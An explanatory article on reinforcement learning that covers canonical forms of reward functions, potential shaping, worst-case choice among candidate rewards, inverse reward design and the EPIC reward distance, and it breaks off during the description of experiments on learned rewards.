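# Canonical forms for reward functions and their use in worst-case choice between rewards

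## Rewards, potential shaping and worst-case choice

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions in sequence. A designer describes a task with a reward function, which assigns a number to every step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a high total. Different reward functions can describe the same task, because they can give behaviours different totals and still rank them all in the same order. A canonical form is a single reward function chosen to represent all those equivalent to it, as 1/2 represents 2/4 and 3/6.

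Researchers devised canonical forms to measure how far apart two reward functions are. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) tied such distances to the loss that can result from optimising the wrong reward. Canonical forms are also relevant when a designer has several candidate rewards, does not know which is right, and wants behaviour that does tolerably under all of them. One common rule picks the behaviour whose worst result across the candidates is best. This rule compares totals across different rewards, so its answer depends on how someone happened to write each reward down.

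### States, policies and return

The usual model of a sequential task is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. These probabilities are the dynamics of the environment. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and battery level, and the dynamics would include the chance that a wheel slips. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step, and a policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

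Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, which also keeps endless sums finite: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10. The return of a policy is the discounted sum that it collects on average from the start:

J(π) = E[ R(s0, a0, s1) + γR(s1, a1, s2) + γ²R(s2, a2, s3) + … ]

The average runs over the starting state, the policy's randomness and the dynamics. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return.

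J can also be written as a sum over transitions instead of over time, which makes much of the later mathematics easier. A policy's occupancy measure, d(s, a, s′), is the expected number of times it makes the transition from s by a to s′, with a transition at time t counted as γ^t. The return J(π) is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for its transition, or equivalently the inner product of the occupancy measure with the reward. The counts add up to 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, so a policy can change only how that total is distributed among transitions. The policy affects J only through d, and J is linear in each of d and R.

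### The shaping theorem

Many tasks give a reward only at the end, so a learning algorithm gets little feedback before then. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, but these can mislead the agent. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, gave agents in small grid mazes a bonus for every step towards the goal and no penalty for steps away from it. They calculate that an agent shuttling between two neighbouring squares collects about 2.0 in discounted bonus, while the reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. No agent learned the task in 20 training runs with this bonus.

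Potential shaping avoids the trap. The designer picks a potential Φ, any function that assigns a number to each state, and replaces the reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A step into a state of higher potential now earns a bonus, and stepping back out costs about as much. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change leaves the set of optimal policies as it was in every environment, whatever the potential. (According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975 under the name "transformation method".)

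The proof is a telescoping sum. Take any path s0, s1, s2, … and add up the discounted shaping terms over the first T steps:

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + …

The γΦ(s1) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s1) in the second, the γ²Φ(s2) in the second cancels its counterpart in the third, and so on down the line. Only the two ends survive, γ^T Φ(sT) − Φ(s0). If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the first of these shrinks to nothing as T grows. Every path therefore loses exactly Φ(s0), and averaging over starting states gives

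J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s0)].

The starting state does not depend on the policy, so the shift is the same for every policy. Shaping therefore preserves the whole ranking of policies and the size of every difference in value between them, which is more than the theorem requires.

Occupancy measures give the same result without tracing individual trajectories. An agent can leave a state only after starting or arriving there, so the discounted departures from s equal the probability of starting in s plus γ times the discounted arrivals at s. In the inner product of d with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the arrivals therefore cancel against the departures, leaving only the term from the starting distribution.

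*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the converse for single paths. If the returns of two rewards differ by the same constant k on every path from a state s, then each reward is a shaped version of the other, and the potential from the first to the second has Φ(s) = −k. Adding a constant c to the reward on every step of a task that never ends is therefore shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) everywhere, and it raises every return by c/(1 − γ).

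Potential shaping needs more care in tasks that end. If an episode stops at step N, the leftover term γ^N Φ(sN) does not vanish, and it depends on where the episode stopped, which the agent can influence. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two terminal states. The first gives reward 0 and has potential 1000, and the second gives reward 100 and has potential 10. After shaping from a state of potential 0, the first is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above 10/99 the agent prefers the first, despite its lower original reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode terminates fixes this. A constant bonus per step then no longer counts as shaping, and where episodes can vary in length it rewards the agent for prolonging them.

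The other half of the 1999 theorem is that if a designer who knows nothing about the dynamics adds some F(s, a, s′) that is not a potential difference, the addition changes which policies are optimal in at least one environment. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) explain why in *Calculus on MDPs* by analogy with physics, where the work done by a conservative force depends only on the end points of a path. If the total of F is the same along all endless paths from the same state, F is potential shaping. Otherwise, suppose the base reward is zero everywhere, so that every policy is optimal, and the agent can choose between a path with a higher total of F and one with a lower total. Adding F makes only the path with the higher total optimal.

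The original proof assumed that the designer knows so little about the environment that any state might lead to any other. But someone who builds a grid maze knows that the agent cannot teleport across it, even if they are unsure where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues showed that potential shaping is still the only safe addition under a weaker assumption, which is that wherever two different next states are possible, different actions could lead to them.

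Shaping can still affect how fast an algorithm learns, because the guarantee covers only totals. In one of the two mazes, Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that a potential based on the shortest path to the goal sped up learning, while one based on straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit and more than doubled early deaths in lava. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) let a small model that takes in images and text build the potential, reasoning that its mistakes can slow learning but cannot change the goal. So a reward function may well already include a potential that someone chose to speed up training, with good reason to believe it was harmless.

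### Which rewards are equivalent

Shaping changes a reward without changing the order of policies. So does multiplying the reward by a positive constant, since this multiplies every return by that constant. The remaining change of this kind is next-state redistribution, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) introduced as S′-redistribution. It alters how the reward depends on the next state while keeping the expected reward for each state and action the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal chance, a reward of 10 for reaching one and 0 for the other has the same expected value as a reward of 5 for each. The reward for a transition that cannot happen can take any value, because it does not affect the expected reward.

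Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if some combination of potential shaping, next-state redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. The result assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable.

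The proof turns on the linearity of return. The occupancy measures of all policies fill out a solid region in a space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and each reward defines a linear function on that region. Two linear functions that rank all its points alike must have the same flat slices of equal value, evenly spaced under both, so one function is a stretched and shifted copy of the other:

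J1(π) = a·J2(π) + b for every policy π, with a > 0.

The three changes can account for any a and b. Multiplying R2 by a and then shaping it with a potential of −b at the starting states and 0 elsewhere produces a reward that gives every policy the same return as R1. Skalse and Abate then show, by counting dimensions, that two rewards with identical returns for every policy differ at most by redistribution and by a shaping whose potential averages zero over the starting states, neither of which changes any policy's return.

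The phrase "in a given environment" matters because redistribution, unlike shaping and scaling, depends on the dynamics. If the two next states in the example above have probabilities of 90% and 10% instead, the first version of the reward gives 9 on average and the second still gives 5. Skalse and Abate also show that two rewards can rank all policies alike under any dynamics even though the ratio between their returns depends on the dynamics. Let R1 be 1 when action a1 keeps the agent in state s1 and 0.5 when it moves the agent to s2. Let R2 swap these two values, and let both rewards be 0 everywhere else. Under either reward, a policy's return is a positive multiple of how often it takes a1 in s1, so the two rankings are always the same. But returns under R1 are twice those under R2 if a1 always keeps the agent in s1, and half if a1 always moves it to s2.

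A weaker definition would call two rewards equivalent whenever they have the same optimal policies. This definition is too coarse for worst-case choice, because a cautious compromise between several rewards is often optimal under none of them, and evaluating it requires knowing how suboptimal policies score under each reward.

### Maximin and its two missing numbers

Suppose the true reward is unknown but lies in some set U of candidates, the uncertainty set. Maximin scores each policy by its lowest return over the candidates and chooses the policy with the highest score:

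choose π to maximise min over R in U of J_R(π).

*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) describes worst-case choice as a game in which an adversary picks the worst reward in a set and the agent picks the policy that does least badly. The agent may use a randomised policy, and often should.

The problem already appears in a task with one state, s0, and two actions, a and b, where the episode ends after one step. Of the two candidate rewards, R1 gives 3 for a and 1 for b, and R2 gives 0 for a and 2 for b. A policy is the probability p of playing a. Its return is 1 + 2p under R1 and 2 − 2p under R2. The first return rises with p and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 1/4, and the guaranteed return is 1.5.

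The potential must be zero at the end of an episode, so shaping R2 with Φ(s0) = −4 adds 0 − (−4) = 4 to the reward for each action. R2 becomes 4 for a and 6 for b. By the theorem, the ranking of policies under R2 is unchanged, and b still beats a by 2. But every policy now has a return of at least 4 under R2 and at most 3 under R1, so R1 is always the worst case and maximin always chooses a.

If we keep the zero fixed and change only the scale, dividing R1 by 10 and using the original R2, then R1 gives 0.3 for a and 0.1 for b. The lines 0.1 + 0.2p and 2 − 2p cross at p = 1.9/2.2, or about 0.86.

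| How the rewards are written | R1 for a, b | R2 for a, b | Probability of a | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 1 | 0, 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| R2 shaped with Φ(s0) = −4 | 3, 1 | 4, 6 | 1 | 3 |
| R1 divided by 10 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0, 2 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| R1 doubled | 6, 2 | 0, 2 | 0 | 2 |

All four rows describe the same two rankings of the same two actions, and the problem is not limited to these cases. If R1 is multiplied by k and R2 is raised by c, maximin plays a with probability (2 + c − k)/(2 + 2k), cut off at 0 and 1. With k = 1, moving c from −1 to 3 produces every possible policy. In a larger problem with finitely many candidates, lowering one reward's returns far enough makes it the worst case everywhere, so maximin optimises that reward alone. Raising its returns far enough means it no longer affects the choice. Shaping is supposed to change nothing, but shaping alone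 can make any one candidate determine maximin's choice.

Averaging over the candidate rewards, the obvious alternative to maximin, behaves differently. With equal weights, both actions in the original example average 1.5, and after R2 is shaped both average 3.5, so they remain tied. Adding a constant to every policy's return never changes which policy has the highest average, but rescaling one of the rewards can. If R1 is scaled to a tenth of its size, it hardly counts in the average, and b, which R2 favours, wins by 1.05 to 0.15. Under maximin, the scaled-down R1 gives the lowest returns for most policies, so it has the most influence and the choice moves towards a. Scaling a reward down therefore reduces its influence on an average and usually increases its influence on a worst-case choice, at least when the returns are positive.

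Because equivalent rewards satisfy J1 = a·J2 + b, an equivalence class fixes the function J only up to a zero point (the level of return that counts as 0) and a unit (the amount that counts as 1). Next-state redistribution does not affect maximin because it leaves every return unchanged. Shaping moves the zero point, and scaling changes the unit. Adding the same constant to all the candidates' returns, or multiplying them all by the same factor, does not change the choice. With n candidates, 2(n − 1) numbers can therefore affect the choice but are not determined by the rankings.

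More data about behaviour will not always supply the zero point or the unit either. A common model of an imperfect human demonstrator, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × advantage), where the advantage is the action's expected return minus that of the best action, and β measures how reliably the person picks well. Shaping changes both returns by the same amount, so it leaves every advantage unchanged. Skalse and colleagues, in the paper that introduced redistribution, showed that even unlimited data from such a demonstrator determine the reward only up to shaping and redistribution. The data do not determine the zero point, and they determine the unit only if β is already known, since a person with rewards twice as large and half the β would act the same way. Anyone who applies maximin to rewards learned like this has to get the zero point, and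 usually the unit as well, from another source.

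## Inverse reward design: three choices of zero for a cautious planner

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) encountered the missing zero point in *Inverse Reward Design*, while building a planner for robots whose designers overlook things. In their running example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward that works well on maps of grass and dirt, the only terrain she has in mind. Later the robot meets lava, for which she never chose a value. The reward for lava is therefore arbitrary, and a robot that maximises her reward may drive into it.

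"Inverse Reward Design" proposes treating the designed reward as evidence about what the designer wants. On maps without lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour, so her writing the second is no evidence against the first. The robot should keep both as candidates and plan cautiously where they disagree.

### From a designed reward to a set of candidates

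Rewards in this system are weighted sums of features, which are numbers describing a state, such as whether it is grass. If φ(ξ) is the vector of features added up along a trajectory ξ (the sequence of states the robot passes through), then a weight vector w gives that trajectory a return of wᵀφ(ξ). Let w* be the true weights and w̃ the weights the designer wrote down. The model of the designer is

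P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*ᵀφ̃),

where φ̃ is the average feature total of a robot that plans with w̃ in the training environment. The better the resulting behaviour is by her true standard, the more likely she is to write that reward. This is Boltzmann rationality again, with the same reliability parameter β, applied to a choice among reward functions.

Bayes' rule turns the model round and gives a posterior, the probability of each candidate w once the robot has seen w̃:

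P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior probability, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Computing Z exactly is impractical because each term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations, one that sums over a finite sample of alternative rewards and one that integrates over trajectories. The second amounts to acting as if the robot had watched β demonstrations with average features φ̃. The uncertainty set consists of weight vectors drawn from the posterior.

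Dividing by Z also makes the inference insensitive to the zero point. If re-encoding the features adds the same vector φ0 to every trajectory's total, every trajectory's return under w rises by wᵀφ0. This multiplies the numerator and every term in Z(w) by exp(β wᵀφ0), so the factor cancels and the posterior doesn't change.

### Why the cautious planner needs a zero

Maximising the average return over the posterior is the same as planning with the average weight vector, which discards the uncertainty the inference was meant to capture. So Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot choose its trajectory by maximin over the sampled weight vectors. Re-encoding the features now matters, because the shift wᵀφ0 differs between weight vectors and so moves their zero points relative to one another.

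Their appendix illustrates the point with two actions. For a numerical example, suppose a1 has features (5, 2), a2 has features (1, 3), and the sample contains two weight vectors, w1 = (1, 0) and w2 = (0, 1). Then a1 is better by 4 under w1, and a2 is better by 1 under w2.

| Encoding | a1 under w1, w2 | a2 under w1, w2 | Worst case for a1, a2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 1 | a1 |
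| Subtract the features of a2 | 4, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 | a2 |
| Subtract the features of a1 | 0, 0 | −4, 1 | 0, −4 | a1 |

Once a2 has zero features, its return is zero under every weight vector, and the planner takes it unless a1 does better under all of them. If 999 samples out of 1,000 favoured a1 by a wide margin and one favoured a2 slightly, the planner would still take a2. Letting the robot randomise does not help, because the best probability of playing a1 still depends on the encoding. It is 0.4 in the first encoding, 0 in the second and 1 in the third.

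Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that "rewards are not absolute, they are relative", and that the planner has to compare each return with a reference value. They subtract a separate offset c from the return for each sampled weight vector, and they try three ways of choosing c.

### Three offsets

The first offset gives the initial state a reward of zero under every weight vector. Staying put then has a return of zero under every candidate, so it corresponds to a2 in the second row of the table. The robot moves only if some trajectory beats staying put under all the samples, so it stays where it is when the samples disagree widely. This is sensible if the robot can stop safely, but less sensible if it is a car on a motorway.

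The second offset is c = wᵀφ̃, the return the robot would have earned in the training environment by following the designed reward (in effect, the return of a reference policy run on a different map). A trajectory then scores wᵀ(φ(ξ) − φ̃), so one that exactly reproduces the training features scores zero under every sample. The robot therefore defaults to behaving as it would have in training. Crossing lava adds a term that φ̃ does not contain, and because training provided no evidence about the weight on lava, some sample will probably make that term very negative. A detour over dirt and grass involves only weights that training did provide evidence about.

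The third offset compares a trajectory with the alternatives available on the current map:

c = log ∫ exp(wᵀφ(ξ)) dξ.

With this choice, a trajectory's score is the log of the probability that a Boltzmann-rational planner with weights w would pick it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the offset as the expected reward across trajectories, but c is not an ordinary average, because high returns dominate a sum of exponentials. When one option's return is much higher than the rest, c is close to that return and the score is close to minus the regret. In the two-action example, c is 5.02 under w1 and 3.31 under w2. Action a1 scores −0.02 and −1.31, while a2 scores −4.02 and −0.31, so a1 has the better worst case. If a2 means staying put, then given the same evidence, a robot using the first offset stays put and a robot using the third takes a1.

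### Worst case per trajectory or per step

The planner can also take the minimum before or after adding up rewards. It can total a trajectory's reward under each weight vector and take the lowest total, or it can take the lowest reward at each step and add those up. Suppose a trajectory crosses two unfamiliar cells, the first worth −5 under w1 and 0 under w2, and the second worth 0 under w1 and −5 under w2. The lowest total is −5, but the sum of the lowest rewards is −10, even though neither weight vector gives both cells a negative reward.

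The per-step version is more cautious than any single candidate warrants, yet it did much better in the preliminary tests. The choice between per-step and per-trajectory minimisation also made more difference in those tests than the choice of offset. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because the inference is approximate. A limited sample of weight vectors will probably include one that penalises lava heavily, but it may not include one that captures the worst case for every type of terrain at once. Per-step minimisation also produces an ordinary reward function that an ordinary planner can use, whereas the per-trajectory version requires linear programming.

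However, the per-step worst case can change when a candidate is replaced by an equivalent one. Take two candidates that both give 0 on each of two steps, and shape one of them so that it gives +10 and then −10. Its total is still 0, so the per-trajectory worst case is still 0. But the per-step worst case falls to −10, because the minimum is 0 on the first step and −10 on the second. Subtracting a constant from each candidate's return cannot fix this, because shaping has changed how the reward is spread along the trajectory.

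### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the system on grid maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, with dirt and grass in the same ratio as before (66.5% and 28.5%). The researchers compared a robot that maximised the designed reward literally with robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning, and measured the share of runs in which each robot touched lava.

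In two simple conditions, the robot had direct indicators of terrain. The first condition tested for side effects by giving lava its own indicator, which never appeared in training. The second tested for reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well on the written reward by exploiting a flaw in it. The robot had two terrain sensors whose readings always matched in training, but in testing one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The cautious robots touched lava less often than the literal one in both conditions. In the second condition, they headed for the terrain that both sensors registered as the target.

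Two harder conditions replaced the indicators with random 50-dimensional observations generated by each terrain type. The intended values were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 observations of the three known terrains, and the results were much like those in the simple conditions. In the other, she first trained a classifier to label each cell as one of those terrains and then rewarded the labels, and every method did worse. The classifier often mistook at least one lava cell for the target, and the linear rewards used in the inference were a poor match for the non-linear classification step.

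An earlier, preliminary test compared the offsets on the two simple conditions, and the training-features offset did best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the training and test maps, which usually left a familiar kind of route open, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. The result is weak evidence for that offset in general, because a map with 5% lava is close to the ideal case for a robot that defaults to what it did in training. The measure also covers only lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would score perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids unknown terrain avoids a pot of gold as well as lava.

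### What later planners kept

Some follow-up work kept the inference but not the worst-case planning. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, had the system ask the designer to choose between a few reward functions at a time, which reveals how she ranks suboptimal behaviours. In simulation, this led to better behaviour in new environments than the original method after as few as five questions. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, had the robot propose environments in which the current reward is likely to fail, so that the designer sees problems like the lava before deployment. Both teams evaluated plans made with the posterior mean, which removes the dependence on the zero point, but the candidates' units still affect the average.

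In his thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) notes that the minimum over a set of samples approximates value at risk, the level below which returns fall only with some small probability. This is a softer criterion than the true worst case, and the number of samples determines how cautious the robot is. On average, the lowest of 10 random draws is at about the 9th percentile and the lowest of 100 is at about the 1st.

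Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replaced the minimum with conditional value at risk, the average over the worst few per cent of candidates. Their method accepts a posterior from inverse reward design, though they tested it on one learned from a demonstration. They also compared two zero points directly. On a map of white and red cells, the demonstrator crossed only white ones, so the reward for entering red cells remained uncertain. Given 2,000 sampled rewards, a planner that maximised its average return over the worst 5% took a short cut through a red cell. A planner that first subtracted the demonstrator's return under each reward avoided red cells.

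The two planners differ because some samples give white cells a very low reward and red cells one that is only slightly lower. These samples are among the worst by raw return, and the best protection against them is a short path. Subtracting the demonstrator's return cancels much of the penalty for white cells, because the demonstrator crossed them too, so the planner mainly guards against samples in which red is terrible. The choice of zero therefore determines which mistake the robot is cautious about. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that a robot measured against the demonstrator can still improve on the demonstration, rather than just copy it, where the posterior leaves little doubt that a state is good or bad.

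*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines queries over batches of environments with cautious planning. Liampas compared the per-step minimum with a rule that subtracts the variance of a state's reward from its mean. Subtracting the variance without scaling it gave the best results. The robot tended to stay near its start when he multiplied the variance by 100 or took the minimum over 100 samples, a failure he calls "blindness to success".

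A planner that penalises spread still needs a zero point. In the two-action example, mean minus variance is higher for a1 in the original encoding (1.25 against 1) but higher for a2 once a2 has zero features (0 against −4.75). Subtracting two standard deviations from the mean reverses the choice in the same way. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this two-standard-deviation penalty on a grid with one tile of unknown reward. An agent that plans on the mean crosses the tile, because crossing has an expected return of 8.0 and going round has 5.2. The penalty lowers the value of crossing to 2.7, so the agent goes round.

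### The missing unit

The three offsets only subtract from the reward, so none of them fixes its unit. The posterior can contain both w and 2w, which rank all trajectories alike. Of the two, w gives the lower score to trajectories above the zero point, and 2w gives the lower score to those below it. The choice therefore depends on how much the sampled vectors vary in size, which is largely determined by the prior and the assumed β.

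Rescaling a single candidate can change the plan. In the two-action example, multiplying w2 by 5 and reapplying the third offset lowers the worst score for a1 from −1.31 to −5.01 but leaves the worst score for a2 at −4.02, so the planner switches to a2. Putting a fixed behaviour at zero gives partial protection. Rescaling then cannot change whether a trajectory beats that behaviour under every candidate, because it never changes the sign of a score. It can still change which improvement the planner picks. If trajectory A beats the fixed behaviour by 4 under the first candidate and 1 under the second, and trajectory B beats it by 2 under both, maximin picks B. After the second candidate is multiplied by 5, maximin picks A.

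Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, fix both the mean and the standard deviation of the candidate rewards. Their uncertainty set contains every reward that has a given correlation with the designer's reward, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. The choice of 0 and 1 does not affect which policy is best. Nothing constrains the candidates where the reference policy never goes, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad, which is the most extreme form of the lava problem.

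This unit can still differ between equivalent rewards. Potential shaping can raise the standard deviation without changing any difference in return between policies, so dividing by the standard deviation makes those differences smaller for the shaped reward than for the original.

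## EPIC: comparing rewards after averaging out shaping

A standard deviation would be a better unit if we could first remove the shaping from a reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) found a way to do this in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, though their aim was to judge a learned reward function without training a policy on it.

Researchers usually check a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. Training is slow, and a good reward can look bad if the training algorithm fails to optimise it. The check can also miss a reward's faults if they don't matter in the test environment. Suppose a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the system learns the order A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, so the test misses the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

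Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) compares a learned reward directly with a trusted one. It rewrites both in a canonical form that removes potential shaping, then measures how strongly the results correlate. Unlike most benchmarks, real tasks rarely come with a trusted reward. For these tasks, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with one another, because a result that different methods agree on is more likely to be right. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls EPIC the pioneering distance of this kind.

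### The canonical form

To put a reward R in canonical form, choose one distribution over states and another over actions. Let S and S′ be independent draws from the first and A a draw from the second. Then

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ].

Each term in the expectation is an average reward for taking a random action and landing in a random state. If g(s) = E[R(s, A, S′)] is this average for an agent that starts in s, the formula becomes

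C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γg(s′) − g(s) − γE[g(S)].

The first term is the original reward, and the next two are potential shaping with g as the potential. The last is a constant that brings the overall average to zero. In a task that never ends, C(R) therefore ranks policies exactly as R does.

Every shaped version of R has the same canonical form. To see this, suppose we shape R with a potential Φ whose average over the state distribution is m. The table lists what the shaping adds to each term.

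| Term | What shaping with Φ adds |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γE[R(s′, A, S′)] | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| −E[R(s, A, S′)] | Φ(s) − γm |
| −γE[R(S, A, S′)] | γm − γ²m |

The additions sum to zero. Raising Φ(s) lowers the reward for each transition out of s and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The last row relies on S and S′ having the same distribution, which means Φ has mean m under both.

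The canonical form is the only shaped version of a reward in which a random step out of any state has an average reward of zero.

The formula does not depend on the environment's dynamics. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because a transition that is impossible in training may be possible in deployment. But EPIC therefore evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike any in their training data, a problem that *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) try to fix.

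Gleave and colleagues recommend broad distributions over states and actions, so that no single transition matters much. They prove that if the reward for taking action u in state x and reaching state x′ changes by λ, the shaping terms change by at most λ(1 + γP(x))P(u)P(x′), where P is the probability of each state or action. With four equally likely states, two equally likely actions and γ = 0.9, this bound is about 0.15λ.

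### The distance

EPIC then compares the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution of transitions. The distance is

D(R1, R2) = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation between C(R1) and C(R2). The distance is 0 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion, 1 when they are exact opposites, and about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated.

The scale of a reward doesn't affect the correlation ρ, because ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Doubling one reward doubles both the covariance and that reward's standard deviation, so ρ stays the same. Adding a constant to a reward changes neither the covariance nor the standard deviations.

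The distance can also be written as a gap between two normalised rewards. Let X and Y be the two canonical rewards after subtracting the mean of each and dividing by its standard deviation. The expected value of (X − Y)² is then 1 + 1 − 2ρ, which is 4D². Taking the square root gives

D(R1, R2) = ½ ‖ C(R1)/‖C(R1)‖ − C(R2)/‖C(R2)‖ ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the L2 norm, the root-mean-square value over the coverage distribution. Here the canonical form removes the shaping and the division removes the scale.

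This second formula does not subtract any means, so it holds only if the canonical rewards already average zero over the coverage distribution. They do if the state, action and next state are independent under that distribution and follow the distributions used in the canonical form. Skalse and colleagues point out that the formula depends on this match, and that the original paper left this somewhat ambiguous. In most of their experiments, Gleave and colleagues used independent draws for the canonical form but computed the correlation over transitions from real rollouts.

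### The regret bound

Let π1 and π2 be optimal policies for R1 and R2. Gleave and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions,

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ 16K‖R1‖ D(R1, R2) / (1 − γ).

The left side is the regret under R1 from following the policy that is optimal for R2. K must be large enough that, at every time step, the probability that either of the two policies makes a given transition is at most K times that transition's probability under the coverage distribution.

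The 16 is the product of the factors 2, 2 and 4, which come from three steps in the proof. First, the regret is at most 2K/(1 − γ) times the average absolute difference between the two rewards. Second, for the normalised canonical rewards, this average difference is at most their L2 distance, which is 2D. Third, undoing the normalisation multiplies the regret by ‖C(R1)‖, which is at most 4‖R1‖ because the canonical form is a sum of four terms, none with a larger norm than R1.

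The bound is loose. In an example with four states, two actions, γ = 0.9, uniform coverage, and a reward of 8 in one state and 0 in the others, ‖R1‖ is 4 and K can be as high as 4 × 4 × 2 = 32. With K = 32, the right side is 20,480 × D. No policy can lose more than 80, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.004. Even with K = 1, the smallest value possible, D has to be below 0.125.

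The more useful, qualitative result is that the regret goes to zero as the distance does, in any environment where the coverage distribution includes the transitions the optimal policies make. This holds even in environments the designer has never seen. Gleave and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous states and actions if the rewards vary smoothly. They also show that no reward distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies have the same return and the regret is zero, however different the rewards are.

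A bound that covers only optimal policies is not enough for worst-case choice, because the maximin policy is often optimal for none of the candidate rewards. Skalse and colleagues extended the bound to any pair of policies, but also proved that EPIC cannot bound regret as a share of the range of achievable returns.

### Tests on hand-designed rewards

Gleave and colleagues found no established methods to compare EPIC with, so they built two. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) is the Pearson distance between the total rewards of whole episodes. Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) uses gradient descent to search for the version of one reward closest to the other.

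Both baselines have problems because rewards have no fixed zero or unit. Shaping shifts an episode's return by the potential of its starting state, so if the starting state varies, shaping can give ERC any value. NPEC cannot search over versions of both rewards at once, because every equivalence class contains rewards arbitrarily close to zero. It therefore holds one reward fixed and divides by that reward's distance from zero, and the result can depend on which reward it holds fixed.

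One test task was PointMass, in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. A sparse reward gives 1 within 0.05 of the origin, and a dense reward is a shaped version of it, so the distance between them should be zero. EPIC computed a distance below 0.001. For one such pair, ERC gave 0.56, and NPEC gave 0.58 because its search stopped before reaching the nearest point. A quick version of EPIC made all 25 of the task's comparisons in 17 seconds, with confidence intervals no wider than 0.023. NPEC took more than eight hours and had intervals as wide as 0.316.

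EPIC also distinguished two rewards that a rollout could not. On a three-by-three grid, rewards called Path and Cliff have the same optimal policy if the agent always moves where it intends to. If the agent can slip, the optimal policy under Cliff incurs a penalty of 1 to stay away from a drop with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

ERC did better than EPIC at comparing rewards for running with rewards for backflips in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between any running reward and any backflip reward, as if they were unrelated, while ERC gave lower distances when both rewards favoured the same direction.

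### Tests on learned rewards

The main experiment tested whether EPIC distance predicts how well a policy trained on a learned reward performs. It used PointMaze, where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards in four ways: by regression on true reward values, from preferences between short trajectories, and by two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from expert demonstrations. The reward depended only on the state in one version of AIRL and also on the action in the other. They added a fifth reward, Mirage, designed to make the distances misleading.

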